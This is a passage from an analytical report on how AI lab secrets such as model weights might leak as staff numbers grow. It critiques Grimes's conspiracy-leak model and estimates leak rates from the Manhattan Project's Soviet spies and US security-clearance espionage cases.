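A footnote to Kloptdatwel's *lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website, explains a second flaw that the correction left in place. Grimes's formula should use the average number of leaks per year, which is about pN, but it uses the chance of at least one leak in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare, since an average of 0.01 leaks a year means about a 1 percent chance of at least one. But a group that averages five leaks a year has a 99 percent chance of at least one, so the formula uses 0.99 where it should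 use 5.

His yearly term therefore cannot exceed 1, however large N grows. At that maximum, the chance of exposure is 63 percent after one year and reaches 95 percent only after three. This explains why his estimates for very large groups are longer than the basic model's. He found that 714,000 drug-company employees hiding a cure for cancer would take 3.17 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, while 411,000 people at NASA hiding a fake moon landing would take 3.68. The basic model, with the same p, gives about one year for the drug companies and 1.8 for NASA.

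In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes divided his leak rate by 52 and counted in weeks. He found that 886,640 drug-company employees would reach a 95 percent chance of a leak in 45 weeks, whereas his older yearly formula gives just over three years. The only difference is the unit of time, which should not affect the answer. In the weekly version the term is so small that the limit hardly matters, and the basic model gives almost the same result, 44 weeks.

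The flaw hardly affects the results for small groups, but for a group the size of a large AI lab it understates the chance of a leak. For 5,000 people at Grimes's highest rate, his yearly formula gives an 88 percent chance of a leak over three years instead of 97 percent. For 10,000 people at a rate of 1 in 10,000, it gives 85 percent instead of 95 percent.

### How far to trust the estimates

The paper estimates p from only three cases. In the same comment thread, Martin Robbins argued that three examples, one of which gave a rate more than 50 times the other two, could not give a general value of p, and Richard Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none. Even if the headcount is right, a single exposure also gives a very imprecise estimate of the underlying rate. A secret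 that comes out after six years is statistically compatible with anything from about one exposure every 240 years to one every 20 months.

The headcounts are doubtful. Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used the size of whole institutions, which is weak evidence of how many people knew. If only 1,000 of the NSA's staff had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give a p of about 123 in a million, 30 times Grimes's estimate. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, when he judged that withholding penicillin had made it unethical, although the doctors had deceived the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate to about 2.6 in a million.

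Grimes could only study secrets that came out, so his sample leaves out the ones people kept, and nobody knows how many of those there are. If most secrets of this kind survive, his method overstates p. He accepted that this might bias his results, but thought his cautious headcounts more than made up for it, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly.

For weights and research secrets, the most serious problem is that Grimes measured public exposure, and Hagen points out that leaks often don't lead to it. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, disclosed information about the agency's surveillance before Snowden did, but few people paid attention until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before the press took it up. In each case, the first leak came before the date Grimes used, so the true leak rate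 was higher than his estimate.

A foreign intelligence service can test a stolen insight without making it public, and has good reason to keep quiet about where it came from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This would be reassuring if thefts normally became public, but a silent theft leaves no public trace, so the record is also compatible with Harris and Harris's belief that China has already penetrated every American frontier lab.

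People who leak to newspapers also have different motives from people who leak to spies. Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems at the FBI laboratory, objected to what their employers were doing. Most employees would have no such objection to a cheaper way of training a model, but the method would be worth a great deal of money to a rival. Grimes's figures therefore measure whistleblowing more than espionage, and the rate of espionage could be higher or lower. Evidence about theft and spying has to come from other sources, such as the records of cleared government employees.

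Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators themselves. Hagen cites M. Dentith, another philosopher, who concludes from this that the cases do not measure what Grimes wanted to measure. The objection matters less for an AI lab, where the question is how many people can reach a secret, not how many are in on a plot. All three men had access through their jobs, so a count of people with access would have included them.

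The basic model still works if p varies from person to person, because only the total matters. A thousand people at 1 in 10,000 pose the same risk as 990 people at 1 in 100,000 and ten at about 1 in 110. If a lab's risk is as uneven as in the second case, and the lab could identify those ten people, removing them would reduce the risk far more than cutting the staff in half.

The assumption of independence matters more. Colleagues share a workplace culture, a recruitment process and security software, so their risks tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that a project of 5,000 people is equally likely to have a good culture, with a p of 1 in 100,000, or a bad one, with a p of 19 in 100,000. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak over three years is 14 percent with the good culture and 94 percent with the bad one. That makes 54 percent overall, compared with 78 percent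 if everyone's risk is independent. Shared causes therefore make it more likely that there is no leak at all, but when leaks do happen, there tend to be more of them.

The assumption that one leak is enough holds for weights and compact ideas. But stealing a lab's whole training process may take several sources over several years, so the probability model overestimates the danger for that kind of secret.

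### How the leak rate changes as a project grows

The calculations so far hold p constant as N changes, but growth could raise or lower it. If a project grows from 1,000 to 5,000 people and p stays at 1 in 10,000, the three-year chance of a leak rises from 26 to 78 percent. If growth doubles p, the chance rises to 95 percent. To keep the chance at 26 percent, the project would have to cut p to a fifth, or 1 in 50,000.

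Large organisations have some advantages in lowering p. Software that flags unusual downloads costs roughly the same to develop whether it watches 500 people or 5,000, so a bigger project can get more of it for the same spending per person. Vetting doesn't scale this way, because each new employee needs a separate check, and a lab that hires quickly has less time for each one. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the background checks that most technology companies buy are not good enough to stop agents of a foreign state. North Korean operatives have got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's computers running so that the operative appears to work there.

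Better vetting would reduce p, but not to zero. Delaney and colleagues write that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the danger, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard was meant to stop. If no company can push p below some minimum above zero, risk will grow with headcount even at the best-run lab.

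Employees may have less reason to stay loyal as a project grows. Many technology companies give their staff shares, so an employee who leaks secrets loses money if the leak lowers the company's value. Suppose that employees own a tenth of a company, split equally among them, and that a leak would cut its value by $1 billion. The leaker would lose $1 million if the company had 100 employees, but only $20,000 if it had 5,000, and a rival could easily cover that. The company could pay people more to keep quiet, but it would have to pay everyone, while the thief has to pay only one person. An annual loyalty bonus of $100,000 would cost $5 million for 50 people with access and $500 million for 5,000.

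Larger groups also make leakers harder to identify. If a technique turns up at a competitor, investigators can interview everyone who knew it when there are ten such people, but they may never find the source when there are 2,000. People considering a leak can anticipate this, so they have less fear of getting caught. Logs of who opened which file help restore that fear, but they do little to deter leaks through conversation. How much loyalty and anonymity matter in practice is uncertain, because these arguments are based on incentives rather than measurements.

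Recruiters also benefit when a lab has more employees to approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe routes including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would accept a bribe. A lab of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of employing such a person. A lab of 5,000 almost certainly employs one, so the recruiter's problem there is finding that person.

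Headcount can matter less, however, when a spy service can approach only a few people. A service that can manage only ten careful approaches a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has a 26 percent chance of recruiting someone within three years, whether the lab has 1,000 employees or 10,000. Extra staff then raise the risk only if they give the service better targets. Headcount would matter much more for accidental disclosures and for employees who volunteer to leak, because neither requires a recruiter.

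Reducing the headcount may not lower the risk of a leak. In his 2016 paper, Grimes suggested that if a conspiracy removed some of its own members, the survivors might panic and become more likely to talk. If each member's chance of talking, p, rises at the same rate as the number of members, N, falls, then pN stays constant and the risk does not fall. Layoffs at a lab could have a similar effect if they embitter the people who remain.

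## The Manhattan Project and Soviet atomic spying

The secrets that Grimes studied mostly came out through people who wanted the public to know, so they are little help in understanding espionage. The Manhattan Project is better evidence because the Soviet Union spied on it throughout. It was a single secret national effort under one general, and it took over research that universities had been doing under separate contracts. Researchers now know a good deal about the spies, because the United States has released the Soviet cables that its codebreakers read, and historians have worked from Soviet intelligence files.

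### Half a million workers and a few hundred who knew

The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, a little below the 129,000 that AI Frontiers gives. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took the number from a once-secret personnel report. The total number of people who worked on the project was higher than the peak because workers kept leaving. At the Hanford construction site in Washington State, a fifth of the workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, though this may count rehired workers twice. The total is the relevant number for a secret that someone can memorize.

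Most people who worked on the atomic bomb learned very little about it. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the combined American, British and Canadian workforce at about 200,000. Only a few hundred of them could have given Moscow sweeping information of vital importance. Many of the rest did not know that their work had anything to do with atomic bombs, and most lacked the scientific training to understand the main secrets or pass them on. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.

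### How Groves divided the work

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, thought people should know only what they needed for their own jobs. The project had three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and assembled the bombs. Laboratories at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley did supporting research.

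The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how Groves's officers restricted information about the project. They organised employees into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss another's work. They divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one who held a piece could work out the whole, and they split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one of the uranium plants received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Officials also kept most of Congress uninformed, briefing only seven members when the project needed more money in 1944.

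Sites shared information under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves agreed with Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos, on what the two sites could tell each other. They could exchange only data that would help the work at both places, and the agreement named the people who could exchange it. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago.

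The rules on sharing information were loosest inside Los Alamos, where the project's secrets came together, because Oppenheimer insisted that scientists could not solve the hardest problems without talking to each other. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes how coloured badges marked what people there could know. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges and knew only their own tasks. Senior scientists wore white badges, which let them attend Oppenheimer's regular lectures on the project's progress and problems.

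### What the security officers counted

Counterintelligence agents on the Manhattan Project handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected espionage cases and about 200 suspected sabotage cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* quotes these totals from the Army's history of the project, which the Energy Department finished declassifying in 2014.

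Some later accounts dropped the word "suspected". A New York Times story excerpted in Batvinis's (2014) *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* reported "200 acts of sabotage and 100 confirmed cases of espionage". The official text does not support this. The National Counterintelligence Center found no wartime sabotage that anyone had definitely traced to enemy agents. At Oak Ridge, for example, someone drove nails through the covering of vital power cables, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

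Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a Bible college's harmless pamphlet. If the project had an average of 100,000 workers over two years, 1,500 cases would be about 75 a year for every 10,000 workers, about 30 times Grimes's highest estimate of the leak rate per person. The comparison is crude because some of the talkers did not work for the project and few gave away anything useful, but it suggests that accidental disclosure is far more common than deliberate disclosure.

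The official history also claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, notes that the history's compilers were mistaken. They could count only the cases they knew about, which included none of the spies at Los Alamos.

### The Soviet sources

Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, and he received clearance for Britain's secret atomic project in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians. Late that year he offered his services to Soviet intelligence.

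Using released files from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, Reynolds (2003) reports in *How atom spy slipped security net* that the German consul in Bristol told the local police chief in 1934 that Fuchs was a communist. Officials gave the warning little weight because it came from the Nazi police. Later, they mainly checked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain, and took a quiet life as evidence that he was safe. One favourable judgement relied on a two-week check of his mail. MI5 officer d'Arcy Hughes objected that such a man was unlikely to cause trouble but might well be passing on information. MI5 cleared him for America anyway, and one officer thought he would be "rather safer" there because he would find it hard to meet communists.

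In 1944 Fuchs worked at Columbia on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and was one of three Britons with access to all of that work. In August he moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he helped develop the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. He gave Moscow detailed written data on gaseous diffusion and the bomb, along with early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. He returned to Britain in 1946, ran the theoretical physics division at the Harwell nuclear laboratory, and kept spying.

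Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, also volunteered to spy. He was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union, so investigators would have had little adult life to examine. He made contact in November 1944 and passed on information about implosion. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, describes his material as less detailed than Fuchs's but important for supplementing and confirming it.

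David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made moulds for the explosive charges in the implosion bomb. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but the Army sent him to Los Alamos in 1944. He did not know what he was working on until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had heard it from Soviet agents who wanted to recruit him, and the chief recruiter was his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass supplied sketches of the moulds, a diagram of the bomb, and a list of colleagues who might also be willing to spy. His own testimony suggests that he could learn things far outside his duties. But he was not a scientist, and he couldn't provide a formula describing the explosive charges when a Soviet official asked for one. The Joint Committee ranked him below the three physicists it studied.

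The fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, was an electrical engineer whom the Army sent first to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and helped prepare the first nuclear test. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) found that his brothers and sister all moved in communist circles, yet he had no known trouble with security officials until 1949, when he was working for the Navy.

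What Seborer gave the Soviets is unclear. A lawyer who had been his intermediary wrote that he "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". But a 1947 Soviet intelligence message described the group he belonged to as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group may have worked earlier for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, whose files would show more. Los Alamos National Laboratory rejects a New York Times claim that he probably knew more than the other three spies. Its records indicate that he had only a limited view of the project.

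George Koval, unlike the others, was a trained intelligence officer. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned in 1940 as an agent of the GRU. When the US Army drafted him in 1943, he left his Soviet years out of his paperwork. According to a CIA (2021) review of Ann Hagedorn's biography *Sleeper Agent*, he was given at most a very cursory background check. The Army sent him to Oak Ridge in August 1944, probably through an ordinary personnel decision rather than Soviet scheming.

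Koval monitored radiation, a job that took him all over Oak Ridge, across the compartments that were supposed to limit what any one person knew. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes a former colleague who called him one of the very few people with access to the entire programme there. In June 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the initiator, the part that starts the bomb's chain reaction. He reported on plant layouts and production methods, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that he met his Soviet contact regularly until early 1946.

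Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and secret communist, never worked at an American site but learned about several. He joined an Anglo-Canadian team in Montreal in 1943 and visited the Chicago laboratory three times. The Americans accepted Britain's written assurance that he was trustworthy. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer samples of enriched uranium and a written report on what he knew about atomic energy.

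Soviet intelligence learned of the British government's early discussions of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project began. OSTI names John Cairncross as the likely source. He did no atomic research, but he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British official who took part in the discussions. Historians identified Cairncross using Soviet files, and he denied it in 1993. Another British official, Donald Maclean, sent Moscow similar news at about the same time. If the historians are right, the first leak came from inside the government, and a national AI project would also have to keep its government informed.

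Secrecy gave Moscow another clue. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

### Why nobody caught the Los Alamos spies in time

The table shows how the authorities finally identified the six people who had worked on the atomic projects.

| Source | First known atomic spying | What exposed him | When |
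|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | Soviet cables that US codebreakers had read | 1949 |
| Nunn May | 1945 | A Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa defected with documents | 1945 |
| Greenglass | 1944–45 | Fuchs's confession led the FBI to a shared courier, who led it to Greenglass | 1950 |
| Hall | 1944 | Soviet cables | Early 1950s |
| Seborer | By 1945 | An FBI informant close to the leaders of the American Communist Party | 1954–55 |
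| Koval | 1944 | An FBI inquiry into another suspect | From 1954 |

The project's own vetting, guards and mail censors exposed none of these spies. By the time the FBI learned about Koval and Seborer, both had left the country. Hall stayed free because he had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass, and because the government did not want to reveal in court that it had read Soviet cables.

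Army and FBI agents did catch other people passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In early 1943 they found that employees of the Berkeley laboratory were giving information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. They caught another Berkeley scientist and several Chicago employees in 1944. The laboratories dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts. The New York Times story therefore overstated the lack of awareness that the Soviet Union wanted the project's secrets, although most of the security effort was directed at other things.

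Groves's officers mainly tried to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the project existed. Any worker might let that slip, so the officers had to watch everybody. According to the Joint Committee, this left too little attention for the few people who would learn a great deal and could help the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

Speed also weakened the vetting. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and Groves recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in decisions about whom to clear. He cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943 because he considered him essential, although an Army counterintelligence officer had reported in June that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. The Army was responsible for investigating the project's workers, although the FBI knew the most about American communists.

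The Army did not investigate the British scientists. It accepted Britain's assurances about Fuchs and Nunn May without asking for the evidence, because Britain was a sovereign state. In 1944 an MI5 officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's "proclivities". Los Alamos National Laboratory counts nineteen scientists in the British mission there, and one of them, Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. A merged AI project might face a similar problem on its first day. It would probably start with thousands of employees whom several companies had vetted to different standards, and checking them all again would delay its work.

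Physical security at Los Alamos was elaborate, but it could not stop people from leaving with what they knew. Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015) that Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read mail there but caught "not one spy". Fuchs was known for scrupulously obeying security rules, and his courier, Harry Gold, had no visible connection to the laboratory or the Soviet embassy. The Soviets also compartmentalized their spying, so although Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, none of them knew that the others were spies.

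OSTI's historians conclude that it was highly unlikely that anyone could have kept spies out, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of Americans who sympathised with communism. Their conclusion is persuasive for the project as a whole, but less so for Fuchs. MI5 had the warning in its files, and its officers questioned his clearance. Without him, Moscow would still have had Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos, but it would have lost by far its best source.

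### Spies per head

Los Alamos had at most about 2,000 people, so its four known spies were about one in 500 of the staff. The rest of the project had about 123,000 employees at its peak. Leaving aside the university laboratories, two known sources worked mainly at the production sites, Koval and an unidentified physicist codenamed MAR, who moved to Hanford in 1943. That is about one in 60,000, a rate more than 100 times lower. Hanford alone had 51,000 employees in 1944, according to the Wikipedia article *Manhattan Project*, and MAR is the only known source among them.

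Some spies must be missing from these figures. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never discovered who it was. An American codenamed QUANTUM, also still unidentified, gave Moscow information about gaseous diffusion in 1943. AFSA (1950), a memo from American codebreakers, claimed that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the Soviet atomic spy ring. At the time, Hall was free and the FBI would not hear about Seborer's spying for years.

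Historians know least about the GRU's sources, so the production sites may have had several more spies like Koval. But matching the rate at Los Alamos would have taken nearly 250 spies. Even if there were 20 undiscovered spies at the production sites and no undiscovered spies at Los Alamos, the rate at Los Alamos would be 11 times higher.

Open discussion does not explain the whole difference. Soviet intelligence had little reason to recruit a bricklayer at Hanford, and the Joint Committee found that it mostly ignored ordinary employees. Los Alamos was full of young scientists and engineers, some of them from the left-wing student circles of the 1930s. Several of the spies also had jobs that would have given them secrets under any rules. Fuchs helped to design the implosion bomb, so a ban on Oppenheimer's lectures would not have kept its design from him. Stricter rules might have done more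 to limit Greenglass, who learned more than his job required.

A fairer comparison would count only people who knew something valuable. The Joint Committee counted four people who betrayed the project among the few hundred who could do serious harm. If there were 400 such people, one in 100 betrayed the project, but the four include Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist on the Canadian project, who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The committee admitted that he might not have passed on anything before then. OSTI now counts him as a wartime spy, though he always denied it.

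The numbers also give a rough per-person leak rate for espionage. Los Alamos operated for about two and a half years before the war ended, so its staff accumulated at most about 5,000 person-years. Four spies in that time is about 8 per 10,000 people a year, more than three times Grimes's highest estimate. At that rate, a project that wanted less than a 10 percent chance of a leak in three years could trust a secret to only about 44 people. With just four cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 20 per 10,000.

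This rate is specific to the period and to Soviet spying. All four spies had communist ties or sympathies, so their betrayals had a common cause, even though they mostly acted without knowing about each other. The same workforce kept its secrets from Germany. According to OSTI, German physicists heard rumours and suspected an Allied bomb project, but no German spy got into it. Half a million people had passed through the project, and the number who would willingly help Hitler was evidently tiny. The number of workers willing to help a particular rival seems to have mattered more than the size of the workforce. For an AI project, the equivalent number is how many of its researchers China could recruit or coerce, which can't be worked out from headcount alone.

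Consolidation also added a danger, because people moved between parts of the project. Fuchs learned about uranium enrichment at Columbia and bomb design at Los Alamos. Koval worked at two production sites, and Greenglass and Seborer were both at Oak Ridge before Los Alamos. Separate organisations would not have moved the same employee from one secret site to another, although a scientist who changed employers could still have carried knowledge between them.

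### How much time Moscow saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The device was virtually identical in design to the American one. Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets vary widely.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Fuchs's colleagues at Los Alamos, as a New York Times science writer reported | At least 1 year |
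| Gordon Dean, Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | 1 to 2 years, from Fuchs alone |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months, from four people |
| The same science writer, William Laurence | At least 3 years, possibly 10 |
| OSTI's historians | Probably at least 12 to 18 months |

The Joint Committee estimated that the American project would have been at least 18 months further along if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow had learned by the end of 1945. The spies showed the Soviet Union which expensive experiments to skip. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, before gaseous diffusion proved far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, so Soviet planners could learn about the best method without paying for the failures. The committee presented its 18-month estimate as a reasonable judgement,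 not a calculation from Soviet records, which it could not see.

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time the spying saved. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and independently repeated all of the work. Most of the labour in building a bomb also goes into making the uranium or plutonium, and Soviet engineers had to work out most of those processes themselves, though spies supplied some information. On this view, a stolen bomb design resembles a stolen algorithmic insight, while stolen model weights would be more like a finished bomb, which none of the atomic spies could deliver.

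In October 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and its estimates later shifted towards 1953. The bomb arrived up to four years earlier than forecast. This gap does not show how much the spies contributed, because the forecasters may have underestimated Soviet scientists and industry.

Koval's contribution is particularly uncertain. When President Putin honoured him in 2007, the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper reported that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb had followed the "recipe" he provided, but a military newspaper has an obvious motive to praise a military spy. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, made a more modest claim to Smithsonian Magazine, that Koval's knowledge of the polonium at Oak Ridge helped Moscow connect the work there with Los Alamos.

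More spies were useful to Moscow even after Fuchs had supplied the central design. Moscow was wary of deception, and Hall, Greenglass and Koval helped it check the information it had. Later leaks of a complicated secret like the bomb can therefore do harm that the basic model leaves out.

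## How often cleared government employees leak or spy

Groves's officers cleared people in a hurry and worried mainly about Germany, so the Los Alamos spies are a poor test of careful vetting. Supporters of a national project expect modern government clearances to work better. The United States has cleared millions of people since the Second World War, and researchers have catalogued the known spies among them, which allows a rough estimate of how often cleared people become spies.

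### Clearance holders and known spies

A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the system, counted 4,243,937 eligible people on 1 October 2019. Of these people, about 2.9 million had access to classified information at the time, and 1.4 million were cleared to Top Secret, according to its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

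Other years are less certain. The official total for 2012 was 4.9 million, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* notes that this was only the third government-wide tally, so nobody has reliable figures for the Cold War. For early fiscal year 2026, the trade website ClearanceJobs gives about 5.5 million people eligible for access to classified information, fewer than 2.4 million of whom had it. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that more than 60 percent of the clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete. Four million is a reasonable round number for the whole period, but it could easily be off by 25 percent in either direction.

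The best count of spies is in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a report from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). It describes 209 American citizens who committed espionage or closely related offences. The count includes people the FBI stopped before they passed anything on, and a few who defected or died before trial. When their offences began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

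Dividing the cleared offenders by the person-years of clearance holding gives a rough leak rate.

| When the spying began | Cleared offenders | Person-years, at 4 million holders | Offenders per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 132 million | 0.39 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 40 million | 1.25 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.36 |
| Whole period | 138 | 276 million | 0.50 |

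The rate for the whole period is one in two million a year. That is about an eighth of the lowest estimate Grimes drew from the PRISM case and about 1/1,600 of the rate at Los Alamos. In the basic leak model, a project of 5,000 people at this rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of a leak in three years. For that chance to reach 10 percent, its staff would have to leak at 14 times the rate of the average clearance holder.

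A national project's size would hardly matter if it could count on that rate. But the rate does not show that vetting keeps people honest, because there is no comparison group of unvetted people with access to the same secrets. The published ODNI report also redacts the share of intelligence-agency applicants who were refused, so outsiders cannot tell how many risky people the process screens out.

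### Why the real rate is higher

The count includes only known cases. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly others that the government has not made public or that nobody has uncovered. If the authorities caught one spy in ten, the three-year chance for the 5,000-person project would rise to 7 percent. Cases can also take decades to become public. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began spying for Cuba in 1983, but the public learned of her only in 2013. People who started spying shortly before 2015 may therefore be missing from the last row of the table.

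PERSEREC's database covers deliberate acts, so it includes almost no careless talk. It also counts people who had given up their clearances as uncleared. Of the 62 uncleared people, ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see, and two more had kept classified documents to sell after they lost access. Adding these 12 to the 138 cleared people raises the rate by 9 percent.

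The largest error comes from averaging over people with very different access. Many clearance holders are soldiers or clerks who never see anything a foreign government would pay for. Among offenders who began after 1989, 26 held Top Secret clearances and 11 held Secret clearances, although in 2019 about twice as many people were cleared below Top Secret as at that level. If that ratio held throughout the period, Top Secret holders offended at about five times the rate of the others. Some of that gap may reflect closer scrutiny of people with better access.

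The weights of a leading AI model would be among the most valuable secrets in the country, so the nearest comparison is with a secret that a foreign service wanted just as badly. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, wanted the names of Soviet officials who were secretly working for the United States. In 1985 alone, three Americans offered it such information: Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI, and Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had fired.

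If 2,000 people had access to some of those names over the ten years to 1985, three spies in 20,000 person-years would be a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 people a year, 300 times the average for clearance holders. At that rate, the project of 5,000 would have an 89 percent chance of a leak in three years. The 2,000 is a guess, and this was one of the worst episodes in American counterintelligence, so the calculation exaggerates the usual danger to a prized secret. Still, it shows that the average can greatly understate the risk among the few people a rival most wants to recruit.

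### What wide access allowed

All five of the people in this table had passed a government background check.

| Person | Job | Access | Time before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Military and diplomatic files on a shared classified network | About 4 months, 2010 |
| Edward Snowden | Contract systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii | Files from across the agency's internal network | About 11 months, 2012–13 |
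| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician in Massachusetts | Top Secret intelligence reports on a network he helped maintain | About 15 months, 2022–23 |
| Aldrich Ames | Chief of a CIA counterintelligence branch | All CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers | Nearly 9 years, 1985–94 |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent and supervisor | The FBI's Soviet sources and investigations | 21 years, with gaps, 1979–2001 |

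Manning, a junior soldier working as an analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks roughly 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. More than half of the documents were field reports from the war in Iraq, which Manning had reason to use, but most of the cables had nothing to do with the job. Anyone with the right clearance could read the cables on the network, partly because the government wanted its agencies to share more after the attacks of September 2001. The Army found out because Manning confided online in a hacker, who reported it.

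Snowden maintained computers, so he could copy material he had no reason to read. A House committee put the number of documents he removed at about 1.5 million, a figure he disputes. He gave some to journalists and then revealed his own name in June 2013. Teixeira took far less, but he posted secret reports about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group for more than a year. Superiors had warned him about looking at intelligence his work did not require, yet he kept his access. Investigators identified him only after members of the group spread the documents to other sites.

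None of these three stayed hidden for more than about 15 months, because Manning confided in someone, Snowden came forward and Teixeira's documents spread online. Ames and Hanssen gave their secrets to a government that kept quiet, as a state that stole AI secrets probably would. Of the 155 people in Herbig's study who passed information, 56 spied for at least five years. She finds it heartening that this proportion has fallen since the early Cold War, but some of the fall may not be real, because someone who started spying in 2012 could not have done it for five years by 2015.

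Ames, who needed money after a divorce, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 with a letter asking for $50,000. Two months later he carried between five and seven pounds of messages out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) says the messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the Soviet authorities executed ten sources he betrayed, and he compromised more than 100 operations. The KGB paid him around $2.5 million.

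Ames had shown plenty of warning signs. He drank heavily and had once left a briefcase of secret papers on a New York subway train. In 1984 the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreigner. A senior official agreed, but there is no record that anyone acted on it. Ames then bought a $540,000 house with cash while earning less than $70,000 a year. He had passed a lie-detector test when he joined in 1962, and he passed two more while spying.

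The first leak that investigators find can hide others, and Howard's leaks made Ames harder to find. The CIA had dismissed Howard in 1983 after a lie-detector test, when he already knew the identities of several sources in Moscow. When sources began to disappear in 1985, the agency at first blamed him. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that his leaks could explain fewer than half of the more than 20 compromised operations.

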